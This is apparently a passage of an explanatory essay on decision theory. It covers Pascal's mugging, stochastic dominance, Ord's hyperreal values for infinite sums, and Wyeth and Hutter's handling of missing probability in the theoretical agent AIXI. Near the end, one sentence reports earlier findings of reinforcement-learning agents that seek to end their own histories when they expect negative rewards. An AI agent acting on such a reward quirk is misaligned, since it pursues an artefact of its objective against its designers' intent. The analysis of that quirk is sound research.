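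Fanaticism also implies that any chance of an infinite payoff, such as eternal happiness, is better than any finite good. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite payoff is better than a certain good, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be better too. A fanatical agent could disregard eternal happiness only if it were certain that eternal happiness is impossible, and an agent using the universal prior can't be certain of this because the prior includes worlds that never end.

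### Stochastic dominance as the only rule

Christian Tarsney defends the view that stochastic dominance is the only requirement on choices between gambles. The rule can compare some gambles with infinite expected values. For example, it ranks a St. Petersburg gamble that always pays one extra unit above the ordinary one. But it leaves many other pairs unranked, including paying the mugger and refusing, when that choice is taken by itself. Refusing almost always leaves you five dollars richer, while paying has a slightly higher chance of saving an enormous number of people.

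Uncertainty about the rest of the world lets the rule rank more options. Let P(b) be the probability that everything we can't affect is worth b lives in total, where b is negative if there is more suffering than happiness. Suppose this background is independent of our choice, which is between saving one life for certain and saving N lives with a probability of p. The gamble dominates if every value of b satisfies

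P(b) ≤ p × (P(b) + P(b − 1) + ... + P(b − N + 1)),

with a strict inequality for at least one b.

For example, if P(b) is proportional to 0.95^|b|, a 10% chance of saving 14 lives dominates saving one life for certain. But the sum in brackets can't exceed 1, so if any value of b has a probability greater than p, no payoff is large enough for the gamble to dominate. Stochastic dominance could require paying a mugger whose story has a probability of 8 × 10^-31 only if the background were spread over more than 10^30 possible totals. Someone deeply unsure about the size of the universe could be that uncertain, so stochastic dominance isn't guaranteed to prevent the mugging.

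Russell calls Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism half-hearted, because under Tarsney's rule a fanatical gamble that is not better than a safe option usually isn't worse either, so you may take the gamble or refuse it. The main views have the following drawbacks.

| View | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Expected value with unbounded utility | separability (if only numbers matter) and the reflection principle |
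| One bound on total value | indifference to what happens far away |
| Separate bounds for near and distant value | the idea that enough good far away can make up for any loss nearby |
| Ignoring small probabilities | the sure-thing principle |
| Denying transitivity | a consistent ranking of options from worst to best |
| Stochastic dominance only | most comparisons between risky and safe options |

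Russell finds every option strange and thinks it is too early to be confident in any of them. Bounded utility keeps most of the formal principles, but only by changing what we value. We can't determine mathematically whether the trillionth victim matters less than the first.

### Ord's infinite values

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) argues that adopting bounded utility to avoid infinite sums is premature. Bounding utility changes how we rank even finite options, for instance by making an extra happy life worth less when many others exist. He proposes keeping utility unbounded and giving divergent sums infinite values of different sizes.

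Ord uses the hyperreal numbers, which add infinite and infinitely small numbers to the ordinary ones. Each hyperreal is represented by a sequence of ordinary numbers. For example, 1, 2, 3, ... represents an infinite number called ω, and 2, 4, 6, ... represents 2ω. Ord gives a divergent sum the value represented by its sequence of running totals, so 1 + 1 + 1 + ... is ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + ... is 2ω.

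To value the St. Petersburg gamble, he adds the contributions in order of payoff. The payoffs 2, 4, 8 and so on contribute 1 each, and all other numbers contribute 0. The running total up to n is log2 n, rounded down, so the gamble has a value of log2 ω, rounded down. This is infinite but much smaller than ω. A 50% chance of playing is worth half as much as playing for certain, whereas the usual calculation gives both the same infinite value.

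But the value depends on the order of addition. If we add the same gamble's terms by the number of coin flips instead, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., or ω. Ord also admits that his method cannot cleanly show that doubling every payoff makes a gamble twice as good. He suggests that adding up results from worst to best, according to their share of the total probability, might solve this.

Sums whose running totals keep changing sign are harder to evaluate. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... are 1, −1, 2, −2, .... The sum is about ω/2 if the odd positions in this sequence count and −ω/2 if the even positions do. A mathematical object called an ultrafilter determines which positions count, but there are many ultrafilters and nobody can fully specify one. Ord treats a claim as definitely true only if it holds for all of them. The heavens and hells in the universal prior can make the running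 total swing between positive and negative in the same way, so we may be unable to say whether the expected value is positive or negative.

Even where the method gives a definite value, an unlikely extreme can still dominate. Ord accepts that his theory is fanatical about infinite payoffs, and guesses that the solution is a limit on how much morality can demand of us, which would sometimes permit us to choose the worse option. He also accepts that a St. Petersburg ticket has infinite value although every prize is finite. Any finite price would be too low, because a version of the gamble that stops after enough flips has a higher expected value.

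### Utility for histories that stop

Even with a bounded utility function, an agent that uses the universal prior to predict a stream has to decide how to value the probability lost when programs stop producing output.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider this question in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which extends the theoretical agent AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions. Missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies, in which case the utility function must assign a value to every history that stops. It can also be interpreted as ignorance about what happens next, in which case the agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability among histories that continue. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which gives the lowest expected utility among these possibilities.

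Suppose the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.3, so 0.2 of the probability is missing. Let a history that continues with 0 have utility 10, and one that continues with 1 have utility -20.

| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Death, with a utility of 0 | -1 |
| Rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 | -1.25 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | -5 |

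The choice of interpretation can reverse a decision. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the history stops before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t count 2^-t as much as their face value. If stopping means death, with no further reward, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, the worst possible continuation still pays 1 at every step, since no smaller reward exists. Always choosing action 2 is then worth

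Σ 2^-t × (2 × 2^-t + 1 × (1 − 2^-t)) = 1 + 1/3,

so action 2 becomes the better choice.

Interpreting the missing probability as death or as ignorance gives the same result if the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation then has the same value as death. The interpretations disagree most when rewards are negative. An agent that expects only negative rewards, and gives death a value of 0, would want its history to stop. Martin, Everitt and Hutter had earlier found suicidal behavior in such agents. If the missing probability represents ignorance instead, stopping doesn't help the agent, because it assumes the worst about what follows.

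Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. The ignorance interpretation also has a technical advantage, because its expected utility can be approximated steadily from below under conditions where this is sometimes impossible with the death interpretation. But they acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and suggest that there might be a better-justified way to rescale the probabilities. Ignorance seems the better interpretation when a program merely fails to make a prediction, because that failure isn't evidence about whether anyone dies.

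Their theorem that an optimal policy exists requires a continuous utility function, meaning that the distant future makes less and less difference to the total. With finitely many possible actions and observations, every such function is bounded. If utility had no lower bound, assuming the worst about any missing probability, however small, would make expected utility minus infinity whenever arbitrarily bad continuations remained possible.
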